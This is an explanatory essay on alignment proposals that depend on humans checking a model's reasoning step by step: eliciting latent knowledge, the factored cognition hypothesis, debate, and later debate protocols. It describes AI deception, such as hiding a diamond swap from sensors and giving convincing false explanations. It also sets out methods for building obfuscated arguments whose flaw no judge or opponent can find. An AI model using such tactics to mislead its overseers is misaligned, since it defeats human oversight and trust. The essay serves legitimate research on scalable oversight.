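# Which AI alignment proposals depend on humans being able to check a model's knowledge step by step

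## What it means for a model's knowledge to be checkable step by step

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it concerns supervision. Developers train a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, by scoring its outputs and adjusting the numbers so that later outputs score better. For many tasks the score comes from a person's judgement, so the training is only as good as that judgement. Most people can tell whether a summary of a short article is fair, but very few can tell whether a plan for rerouting a national power grid is sound by reading it. A model with more knowledge of grids than its supervisor may produce a plan that seems convincing but would work badly in practice.

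Several proposals for supervising such models start from the idea that someone who cannot judge an answer as a whole may still be able to judge the reasoning for it in small pieces. This helps only if there is reasoning for the answer that can be judged this way, which depends on what models know and how they know it.

### Why supervisors want access to a model's knowledge

The worry behind the proposals is that a plan may have consequences the model foresees but the human does not. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. An AI system operates the actuators. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor,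 people say which predicted futures look good, and the system carries out a sequence they would approve of. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. But a sequence that protects the diamond and one that swaps it for a fake can lead to the same footage.

An honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be enough to reject the bad plan, even if nobody understood how the swap worked.

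Barnes and Christiano make the argument in general terms in *Debate update*, a 2020 report on their experiments with human debaters. They set aside harm from incompetence and consider a model that knows what a dangerous action will lead to and knows that people would object. A supervisor who knew everything the model knew would foresee the same result and could train the model away from such plans. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said this line of work does not help if a robot walks off a cliff because its model has no notion of cliffs, since there is no hidden knowledge to extract. She was more confident that full access to a model's knowledge would be sufficient for catching deception than that it is necessary. Christiano and his co-authors ask for less than full access. They want correct answers to questions that already have a clear meaning for a human, such as whether the diamond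 is there, and they accept that a model may use concepts that no human could ask about.

### What a model knows

Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something, so they use informal criteria. Under the central ones, a model knows whether X is true if some feature of its computation reliably correlates with X, and the model lowers its loss (the penalty for bad outputs, which training reduces) by behaving differently depending on X.

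The SmartVault example shows how the test works. Suppose a plan ends with a thief taking the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place. A predictor that ignored the tampering would predict footage of an empty pedestal and incur a higher loss. To predict the footage correctly, it must use, somewhere in its computation, the fact that the camera no longer shows the room.

This is a usefully minimal notion of knowledge. It involves no claim about consciousness or belief, and it excludes what a system could work out later but is not yet using. For example, a Go program that would become strong after a month of self-play does not know the good moves at the start of the month. Most importantly, the notion separates knowing something from being able to report it. The predictor outputs only video, so it can know about the tampering without being able to report it.

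Developers could train a model to explain itself by rewarding explanations that people find convincing, but this would not by itself make the model's knowledge checkable, because people can be convinced by false explanations. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a plain-language account of Christiano's earlier thinking, gives a small example. A model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today based on his pattern of refusing it every third day. The explanation "Bob refuses ice cream when it is cold, and today is cold" is false, but most people would find it more believable than the true one. If the people giving the reward cannot tell true explanations from false but convincing ones, training may produce a model that gives whatever explanation is most convincing.

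So a supervisor needs more than a statement. The supervisor needs support for the statement, in a form that the supervisor can check.

### Short justifications, long ones, and none

A justification here means a set of steps that supports a claim, whether or not anyone reached the claim by those steps. A mathematician may guess a theorem and prove it later, and the proof justifies the theorem even though it played no part in the guess. Similarly, a model may reach an answer through shortcuts that no human would understand, while an ordinary argument for the same answer exists.

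Some justifications are short. A customer who doubts the total on a restaurant bill can check it within a minute by adding up the items.

Other justifications are far too long for a human to read in full but are still locally checkable, meaning that a human can judge each step alone. For example, mathematicians sometimes write proofs in a formal language, in which every line must follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, and have a computer check them. Such a proof may run to millions of lines, but a person with the list of rules could take any single line and say whether it follows.

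Some knowledge seems to have no such set of steps. An experienced radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and says that a grey patch is worrying. If a student asks why, she can point to a blurred edge, but knowing about blurred edges doesn't enable the student to make the same judgment. The radiologist's confidence comes from seeing thousands of earlier films and finding out what happened to the patients. That history is a good reason to trust her, but it isn't a series of steps leading from this film to her verdict.

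### The factored cognition hypothesis

A trained model's knowledge is presumably a mixture of all these. Barnes and Christiano find it plausible that a substantial part of what a model knows has "some long but locally human-understandable argument" for its correctness. They call this the factored cognition hypothesis and treat it as roughly equivalent to the claim that a large HCH tree could compute the answer. HCH is an idealised tree of humans who each answer a question with the help of further humans answering subquestions.

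The hypothesis is weaker in some ways than it may sound. It allows an argument of any length, including one exponentially longer than anything a person could read, and it does not require the model itself to be able to produce the argument. It also covers only "a substantial proportion" of the model's knowledge, and nobody can say what percentage that would be, because defining knowledge by its use provides no unit for counting the things a model knows. An experiment could therefore at best show that the hypothesis holds for a certain kind of question.

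The hypothesis rests on a rough working assumption by Barnes and Christiano that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is reasoning step by step about implications, as in logic or computation, and the other is learning from data and generalising, as in recognising patterns or updating probabilities on evidence. Knowledge from step-by-step reasoning comes with a justification, though the steps may need translating. Knowledge from generalising may or may not have one. A strong chess player often sees a forced mate at a glance, purely from having seen similar positions, and can then write out the moves for a beginner to check, whereas the radiologist has no comparable steps to write out.

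Barnes described the difficulty to Filan in terms of debate, a proposal in which two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Suppose one model defends its answer by saying that a certain heuristic worked on all its training data and seems reasonable in advance. To check this, the judge would have to go back through the training data every time such a question came up. Even if the judge treated the data as a very long justification and confirmed each past case as a small step, they would still have to decide whether the pattern carries over to the new case, which is the step in doubt. Errors are also harder to pin down than in a proof, which a single false line invalidates, because one failure doesn't refute a rule of thumb that works 97 times in 100.

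Human experts provide some evidence of how often knowledge is hard to check step by step. Barnes and Christiano judge that experts are entitled to 90% confidence far more often than they could, in a reasonable time, write down an argument that earns 90% confidence and whose every step a layperson could verify. One reason is that experts have richer concepts, and an argument gets much longer when they have to do without them. (A difference between the basic concepts of a model and those of a human is called an ontology mismatch.) Length alone doesn't count against the factored cognition hypothesis, which puts no limit on it. The other reason is more damaging to the hypothesis, because experts often trust their concepts from experience and a feel for the subject, and have never derived them from anything simpler. If models' concepts have a similar basis, then for some of their knowledge there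 may be no step-by-step argument, even a long one.

### A million leaves and one path

When a long argument does exist, its length need not prevent humans from checking it. The argument can be laid out as a tree, with the main claim at the top. That claim splits into subclaims that together imply it, and each subclaim splits again, down to steps that a human can judge directly. In the interview with Filan, Barnes gives the example of deciding where to go on holiday, which breaks up into questions about climate, the price of flights, and whether a passport will be ready in time.

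If every claim splits in two and the splitting happens 20 times, the resulting tree has 2^20, or 1,048,576, leaves. At one minute per leaf, a person would need almost nine years of full-time work to check them all. Checking a single path from the top of the tree to one leaf takes 20 steps, or 20 minutes at the same rate.

*AI safety via debate* (2018), which set out the debate proposal, builds on this difference. The reason for an answer is the entire tree, which is too large to show to a human, but a single path can be evidence about the whole tree if capable opponents choose it. One debater defends the tree, and the other looks for a flaw by picking which branch to follow at each fork. In the holiday case, one debater proposes a destination, the other objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and the first answers that a faster passport service exists and costs less than the flight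 to the rival destination. The judge has heard only one line of argument, but if the objector could have attacked anything and this attack failed, the rest of the case is probably sound too.

A long chain of argument can be structured the same way. The debater defending it states the conclusion reached at the halfway point, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. Repeating this 20 times narrows a dispute over 1,048,576 steps to a single step.

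*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes debates about a computation made up of *s* elementary logical operations. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other names one result as wrong. The paper proves that the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits to decide correctly. For a computation of 1,048,576 operations, that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed operation, and 3 for its stated result and its two inputs. Only the judge saves effort, since the first debater still writes out more than a million values.

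The proof assumes debaters of unlimited power, and nearly all of the saving depends on the opponent's ability to find the flaw. If exactly one leaf in the tree is false, an opponent who knows where it is can lead the judge there in 20 steps. If the opponent has to guess, a leaf picked at random has one chance in 1,048,576 of being the false one, and the judge would have to check 524,288 leaves for an even chance of finding it.

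### Three conditions

Supervision through step-by-step checking therefore needs more than the factored cognition hypothesis. For a given piece of model knowledge, three conditions have to hold:

1. A locally checkable justification exists.
2. The model can find the errors in a false one.
3. The judge can tell when to rely on it.

The radiologist's verdict lacks the required justification. But even when a true answer has a checkable justification, a debater may be unable to find the error in an argument against it. Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that its makers never released. Two debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that it does, and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks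 some number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above X, so there is none. At least one of these steps must be false. But a debater who could always identify a false step could repeat the question on narrower and narrower ranges until they found the factors, which is believed to be computationally infeasible. The honest debater therefore knows that the argument contains an error but cannot say where. Barnes and Christiano call a long false argument with this property an obfuscated argument.

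They do not think this trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that checking the proof of the test is easy while factoring the number is extremely hard. The judge could then treat a failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof but not for the two-step argument. Being able to tell when to rely on a justification means knowing whether an error in it would have been found.

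The judge can lack that knowledge even when the search for errors is excellent. Suppose an accountant examines 50,000 entries in a company's books, is good enough to catch any false one, and reports that she found nothing wrong. Her report is strong evidence, but the directors who hired her can't tell that it is, because they can't judge the entries themselves and a weaker accountant who had missed a fraud would have given them the same report. Barnes and Christiano describe the corresponding case for models, in which an argument fits the model's own concepts well enough for it to locate any flaw, but the model can't convince the judge of this. Its confidence may rest on an intuition formed from many earlier examples. A human could then check the justification for the disputed claim step by step, but not the grounds for trusting the search for errors.

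## Debate and the arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate depends heavily on the opponent's ability to find errors, because the judge sees only the part of an argument that the opponent chose to attack. Early work on debate showed how much a judge could supervise if the opponents never missed anything. When researchers then had people debate, a dishonest debater could often build a false argument whose flaw a well-informed opponent could not find.

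### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, describes a zero-sum game for two debaters and a judge. Both debaters see the same question, and each states an answer of its own choice, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks as the winner the debater who gave the most true and useful information.

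The two debaters are usually copies of one model, which learns by debating itself many times. People could not judge that many debates, so developers can train a second model to predict human verdicts and let it judge most of them. Once the first model has learned to give answers that withstand criticism, a user can take its opening answer to a question without running a debate.

The rules keep a debate on a single path down the argument tree by punishing a debater who leaves it. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob recommends Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A debater can also win by exposing one flaw, even if all the opponent's other points stand. These rules make sense in training because repeatedly losing with Alaska gives a model an incentive to open with Hawaii next time,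 but they would be strange in an ordinary discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk.

All this depends on what Irving and his co-authors call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether the claim is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### What a weak judge could supervise

To gauge how far debate might reach, *AI safety via debate* replaces the human judge with an algorithm and uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the time or memory they need grows with their size. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube.

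Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If someone else supplies a solution for the judge to check, the range extends to the class NP. A very large sudoku grid, for example, may be hard to fill in but is easy to check. Letting an opponent reply extends the range further, as does each extra turn. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

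Counting primes shows how the judge manages this. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers, far too many to test one by one. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half the same way. After 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

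PSPACE is also the limit for this form of the game, because a computer could find the winner by searching all possible debates one at a time, using no more memory than one transcript needs. Some computations pass through states too large for the judge to read. A debater can then describe a halfway state only vaguely, and can defend the first half of the computation with one exact state in mind and the second half with another.

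*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in 2019, addresses this problem by adding cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can later question about any detail of what the statement meant. The copy does not know which half of the argument is now under attack, so it cannot fit its answers to the dispute. If it answers at random, the opponent can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction. This commits the debater to one exact version of the argument, including details that nobody writes down.

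With this rule, debate can solve any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Barnes and Christiano took this as a sign that debate might work for any answer whose justification can be checked locally, however long that justification is.

Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob can tell which half is wrong only if he knows the true counts. For numbers of up to 1,000 bits, the judge needs only about 1,000 rounds, but the fastest method that Irving and his co-authors cite for finding the counts would take roughly 2^500 steps, more than any computer could ever perform. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 survey of such results, explains that "reaching" a class means that the model's answers are correct if it plays optimally, not that the judge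 could verify them. One commenter objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so proofs about optimal play don't show that any model people could train would be safe. Another thought that such proofs still justify some extra trust, as proofs of convergence do for other training methods. Irving and his co-authors had offered the complexity results only as analogies.

### Physics questions and the rules they led to

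*AI safety via debate* reported the first experiment with debate, which used images of handwritten digits. An honest debater and a liar could see the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge program. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance and could switch between false digits during the game. The result supports making debaters commit to an answer early, but it provides little evidence about long arguments, because the debaters only revealed pixels and could not lie about them.

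In 2019 the OpenAI team moved on to debates in ordinary language, with people in place of the models. To imitate the gap between an advanced model and its supervisor, debaters who knew physics argued before judges who did not. One debater was honest and the other defended a wrong answer. Many of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

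The team wanted questions that people could answer by understanding the problem, and they did not expect debate to work when a debater had only observations to offer. One question that gave them trouble was about the odd behaviour of slinkies. Videos showed clearly what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. The experiments provide little evidence about how often a locally checkable justification exists, because the team looked for questions that had one. They are more informative about whether debaters can find errors and whether judges can tell when to rely on them.

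The early debates were unstructured text exchanges and were unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, and kept returning to the most persuasive part of their case. The team responded by giving the debates a fixed structure. In each round, a debater supports a position with two to four short claims, the opponent attaches objections to them, and one disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round, which should concern a narrow point.

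This made ambiguous language a bigger problem. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase. But the water spills over only if the displacement of ice and air together increases, and it doesn't. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made that step true. Cross-examination deals with this by asking what "the iceberg" meant before anyone knows which step will be attacked. Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team tried replaying a debate from an earlier point whenever an answer surprised the opponent. They also proposed putting the question to a teammate who had read only the early rounds.

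If the rules chose at random which debater would pick the next topic, a dishonest debater could also keep the debate from progressing by returning to the same question whenever they had the choice. The team therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the flaw is can give up points several times and earn them all back on reaching it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no flaw to find.

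Barnes and Christiano list several further rules, each a response to a particular failure:

| Failure | Rule |
|---|---|
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead. | Debaters can dispute which answer is better, given everything claimed in that round. |
| It is unclear whether a claim counts as true, as with "The King of France is bald". | The judge decides which of two answers to a question is better, instead of calling a claim true or false. |
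| A debater who claims 99.99% certainty beats one who correctly claims 98%, and does so 98% of the time. | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities and aim for the highest average score. |
| An honest debater knows that one of two claims is false, but not which. | Debaters give each probability on the assumption that the opponent's earlier answers are right. |

Judges hired through Positly, an online recruitment service, often gave poor verdicts, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team began to accept only people who answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement ensured that the debate questions would still be hard for them. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, a call for volunteers from August 2020, invited outsiders to find flaws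 in the debate rules and offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters.

### How to hide a flaw from everyone

These changes did not help with arguments that were too long or too confusing for either debater. Barnes and colleagues describe an early debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. She was confident that without friction the water must travel equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use the Bernoulli principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had the higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she could not identify the false step.

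A judge might have preferred the perpetual-motion argument because it is simpler, but the team didn't want to depend on that preference. They wanted judges to settle a debate on one small claim, because comparing two large arguments gets harder as the subject gets less familiar.

In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater chooses X so that two claims, that the number has no prime factor below X and that it has none above it, seem about equally likely. If the debate continues into narrower ranges, it ends with the claim that some tiny range contains no factor, which is almost always true. To a judge who cannot follow it, the honest debater's proof that the number is composite looks much like this argument. All its steps are true, but the dishonest debater can say that one of them is false and that nobody knows which. In both cases, one debater defends every step, the other insists that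 there is an error somewhere, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. The argument for F then has two lines:

- (1) A.
- (2) If A, then F.

In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, line 2 is false if A is true, and line 1 is false if A is false. So exactly one line is false, but neither debater knows which.

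If the honest debater asks for support, the dishonest one picks two more statements of the same kind, B and C, and splits each line again:

- (1.1) If B, then A.
- (1.2) If (1.1), then A.
- (2.1) If C, then line 2.
- (2.2) If (2.1), then line 2.

Lines 1.1 and 1.2 together imply A, and lines 2.1 and 2.2 together imply "if A, then F". Again exactly one line is false:

| A | B or C | False line |
|---|---|---|
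| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |

Each case has a probability of one quarter. The dishonest debater can keep splitting cases as many times as they like. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 lines, and exactly one of them is false. Even if the honest debater is certain that F is false, they can only say that any particular line is about 99.9999% likely to be true, while the dishonest debater claims 100%.

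A judge would presumably be suspicious of an argument built from arbitrary statements, so a dishonest debater arguing in ordinary language has to choose subclaims that bear on the question and sound like something an honest debater might say. Each subclaim should be likely to be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should also be substantial enough that anyone who accepts it when it is false can use it to support the wrong answer. After making many such subclaims, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to argue for almost anything.

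Barnes and Christiano thought they could do this for every physics question they had been studying. They published trees for questions about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early forks it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without going through every node.

### Honest arguments can look just as bad

If obfuscated arguments had some recognisable feature, such as length, judges could learn to reject them. Barnes and Christiano drew up trees of honest arguments for comparison and found that these could be large too. One had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement at any leaf was over a claim that one put at about 100% and the other at 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure about a claim in physics, which they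 thought was probably too much to ask. Another honest tree had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a leaf. They expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on one of its nodes, because that part of the argument needed restructuring.

Another possible sign of an obfuscated argument is that it does not reflect how anyone reached the conclusion, but honest arguments often don't either. For example, a physicist who relied on intuition has to justify it to the judge or spell out all the steps it let her skip.

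The evidence for this is fairly informal. Barnes told Filan that even "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the human debates. She said the team had not robustly shown that dishonest debaters could always do this, but had come up with a number of such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a practised debater could probably get good at making them. The team also had not systematically shown the trees to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. In mechanics, Barnes could sometimes tell that an argument looked fishy, because arguments from energy tend to be simpler than arguments from forces, but in quantum physics she would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

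Models could be better than people at constructing arguments whose flaw nobody can find. The theoretical possibility was well known, since Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best strategy in a debate may be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano found that people could often create this situation in ordinary debates about physics.

### Random checks and the retreat to MA

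When neither debater knows where the flaw is, the honest one can do no better than attack at random. If a share *f* of the leaves is false and the judge checks *k* leaves at random, the chance of finding at least one false leaf is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If just one leaf is false in the tree with 1,048,576 leaves, 1,000 random checks will find it about 0.1% of the time. If 1% of the leaves (roughly 10,500) are false, 300 random checks will find at least one about 95% of the time.

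Whether passing random checks is good evidence for an argument therefore depends on how much a single false leaf can change the conclusion. A proof fails if one step is false, so 1,000 successful checks on a million-step proof are hardly any evidence that it is sound. But a few wrong answers barely affect an estimate of how many households own a car if it is based on a million survey answers. It would take a large number of errors to overturn that estimate, and a few hundred random checks would probably reveal them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument only if it was small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong.

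An argument counts as small if it is small relative to all the computation used in training, which may include a very large number of debates. More computing power therefore lets the judge handle larger arguments, but each extra level of splitting doubles the number of leaves. With a thousand times as many checks, the judge could cover a tree only about ten levels deeper.

Barnes and Christiano lowered their claim for debate from PSPACE and NEXP to the complexity class MA. They argued that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA. The letters stand for Merlin, a wizard who supplies a proof, and Arthur, a king who has to check it without trusting him. MA is like NP in that the proof has polynomial length and Arthur can check it in polynomial time, but he may also make random choices and has a small chance of error.

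This gives up most of what debate had seemed to offer. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model with clever internal concepts could handle an argument that was exponentially long in human terms and unpack only the parts in dispute. If the judge can check every step, both debaters can write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can go through them. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments as small or as robust as this requires.

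### Attempts to save the honest debater

One reader of their report suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. This looks promising in the RSA-2048 case, where the honest debater can point to the difficulty of factoring. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work in general. An expert who has solved many physics problems may distrust an argument because its approach feels messy. The new debate would then depend on knowledge learned from examples, the kind that debate handles worst.

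Another reader proposed that both debaters write out a full argument in plain language before the debate starts. Each could then quote from the other's text, and the honest debater would look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement. The researchers liked the suggestion and thought it was close to how they would run debates in practice. But it works only when the argument is short enough to write down, which limits it to problems in the complexity class MA.

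Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) later changed the debate protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win in their version without needing much more computation than its opponent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes this protocol as avoiding obfuscated arguments for problems that break up into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way.

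### Which condition fails

In the 2018 game, obfuscated arguments violate the condition that the model can find the errors in a false justification. True answers can still have locally checkable justifications. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater has a complete proof. In the physics debates, the honest side also had arguments that could be split into steps, although nobody had finished writing out the argument trees.

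The judge usually cannot tell when to rely on a justification, because an argument with a well-hidden flaw and an argument with none lead to much the same debate. Even if the factored cognition hypothesis were true for everything a model knows, debate in its original form would still need a way to tell these two kinds of argument apart.

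## Later debate protocols and what they assume

Since 2023, researchers have changed the rules of debate so that an honest debater can win without locating a flaw that is too hard to find. Each change limits the arguments that debate can handle. Some protocols work only for arguments that a model can write out in full, and others only for arguments that a few errors cannot overturn.

### Writing out the whole argument

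*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In its protocol, the honest debater does polynomial work and the judge does far less, which is why the protocol is called doubly efficient.

"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" models a task as a long procedure that sometimes calls for a human judgement. One example is drafting a legal contract. Every passage has to be right, because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read an entire contract for a single training example would be far too expensive. In a debate, one model supplies a transcript of its reasoning, the other disputes a step, and a human judges only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the contract is. In the simplest case, where people always answer the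 same question the same way, a task that takes *T* steps takes the honest debater time of order *T* log *T*. The honest debater can therefore win in little more time than it takes to do the task, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Obfuscated arguments fail here because the debater has to write out the support for every claim. In the RSA-2048 example, a dishonest debater could no longer just assert that there is no prime factor below some number X. The debater would have to prove it in the transcript, and testing the candidates one by one would take roughly 10^300 steps.

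This requires a stronger form of the factored cognition hypothesis. The original hypothesis allows a justification of any length, but the stronger form requires one of polynomial length that the model can write down and that careful people can judge correct if they take enough time. A model that writes software, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

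### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes back to exploring one path through an argument tree, so nobody has to write out the whole tree. The two debaters have different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true. A debate runs as follows:

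1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The system draws a yes or no at random with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
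4. The system draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then hold. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judges the last claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the human's verdict, and whether she named the right direction.

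Whatever Alice gains in steps 2 to 6, Bob loses, and the amounts at stake grow from round to round.

This change affects how Bob handles Barnes and Christiano's two-line argument for a false claim F, which consists of "A" and "if A, then F". Under the 2018 rules, Bob can only guess which line is false, so he attacks the wrong one half the time. Under the new rules, he first gives F a probability of 0%. After Alice gives her two lines, he assigns a 50% chance that only the first is true and a 50% chance that only the second is. Since he gives no chance to both being true, his probabilities still imply 0% for F, and Alice earns nothing in that round.

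She then has to pick a line, which Bob rates at 50%, and say whether that rating is too high or too low. Suppose she says it is too low. She gains 0.5 if the line is true and loses 0.5 if it is false. Since she can only guess, her expected gain is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. If she had said at the start that F was false, she would have earned the reward in step 1, so lying does worse than telling the truth even though nobody found the false line.

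Bob has to keep his probabilities consistent. If he treated the two lines as independent, each with a 50% chance of being true, they would imply a 25% chance for F. Alice could then say that his original 0% was too low and gain 0.25 on average.

If Alice could tell which line was false, she could exploit Bob's 50% estimate. The main theorem addresses this possibility by comparing how much computation the debaters use. For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that doesn't need much more computation than hers and gives probabilities she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The extra computation depends on the number of subclaims per split, *q*, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*). That factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten.

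The theorem proves that Bob has a good strategy, but the proof builds that strategy from the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. The theorem does not establish whether training would find such a strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested the protocol on language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. They used long-context reasoning tasks with verifiable answers and carefully matched the rewards to the theory. They call the work a study of "incentive misalignment".

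The protocol still needs a locally checkable justification whose lowest-level steps humans can judge, and the argument must also be stable. Nobody has to write the justification out, but an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can answer every subclaim that might come up.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

Stability limits how much doubt about the conclusion can result from small doubts about the subclaims. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

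Suppose 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. If 15 of the 60 turn out to be flawed, only 45 of the 90 still support the drug and the majority is gone. If those 15 are a random selection, each of the 60 studies has a 25% chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certain to be wrong. Since 100% is four times 25%, ρ is 4. Other arguments are much more delicate:

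| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies support the claim, and the majority decides | 15 of the 60 | 4 |
| A proof has ten steps, all of them necessary | 1 of the 10 | 10 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and the majority decides | 1 of the 50 | 50 |

ρ also determines how many debates training needs. With *d* levels of splitting, it takes about ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal about whether Alice's answers are right. Three levels of splits as stable as the one in the drug example would take about 64 debates. In a proof that splits in two at every level, ρ is 2, so 20 levels would take about a million debates, one for each leaf of the tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could eventually give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of noisy evidence.

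They say that stability is needed "only for usefulness, not safety." Suppose Alice honestly defends a correct ten-step proof, and Bob wrongly gives its conclusion a 0% chance of being true. He can support this by claiming that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives every step a 90% chance of being true. His numbers are consistent, and whichever step Alice picks, she can show only that he was off by ten percentage points. If the proof really did contain one hidden error, Bob could give the same numbers and be right. The rewards can't distinguish the two cases, so the protocol treats both as failures. It therefore loses some true answers, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false one.

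This is an advantage over the original game, in which a false answer could win through obfuscation. But the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and it depends on training Bob well enough. It also doesn't help developers who need an answer to a question for which the model has only delicate arguments. They would have to leave the question alone or supervise the answer in some other way.

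An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it for the July 2026 revision, which uses the current definition.

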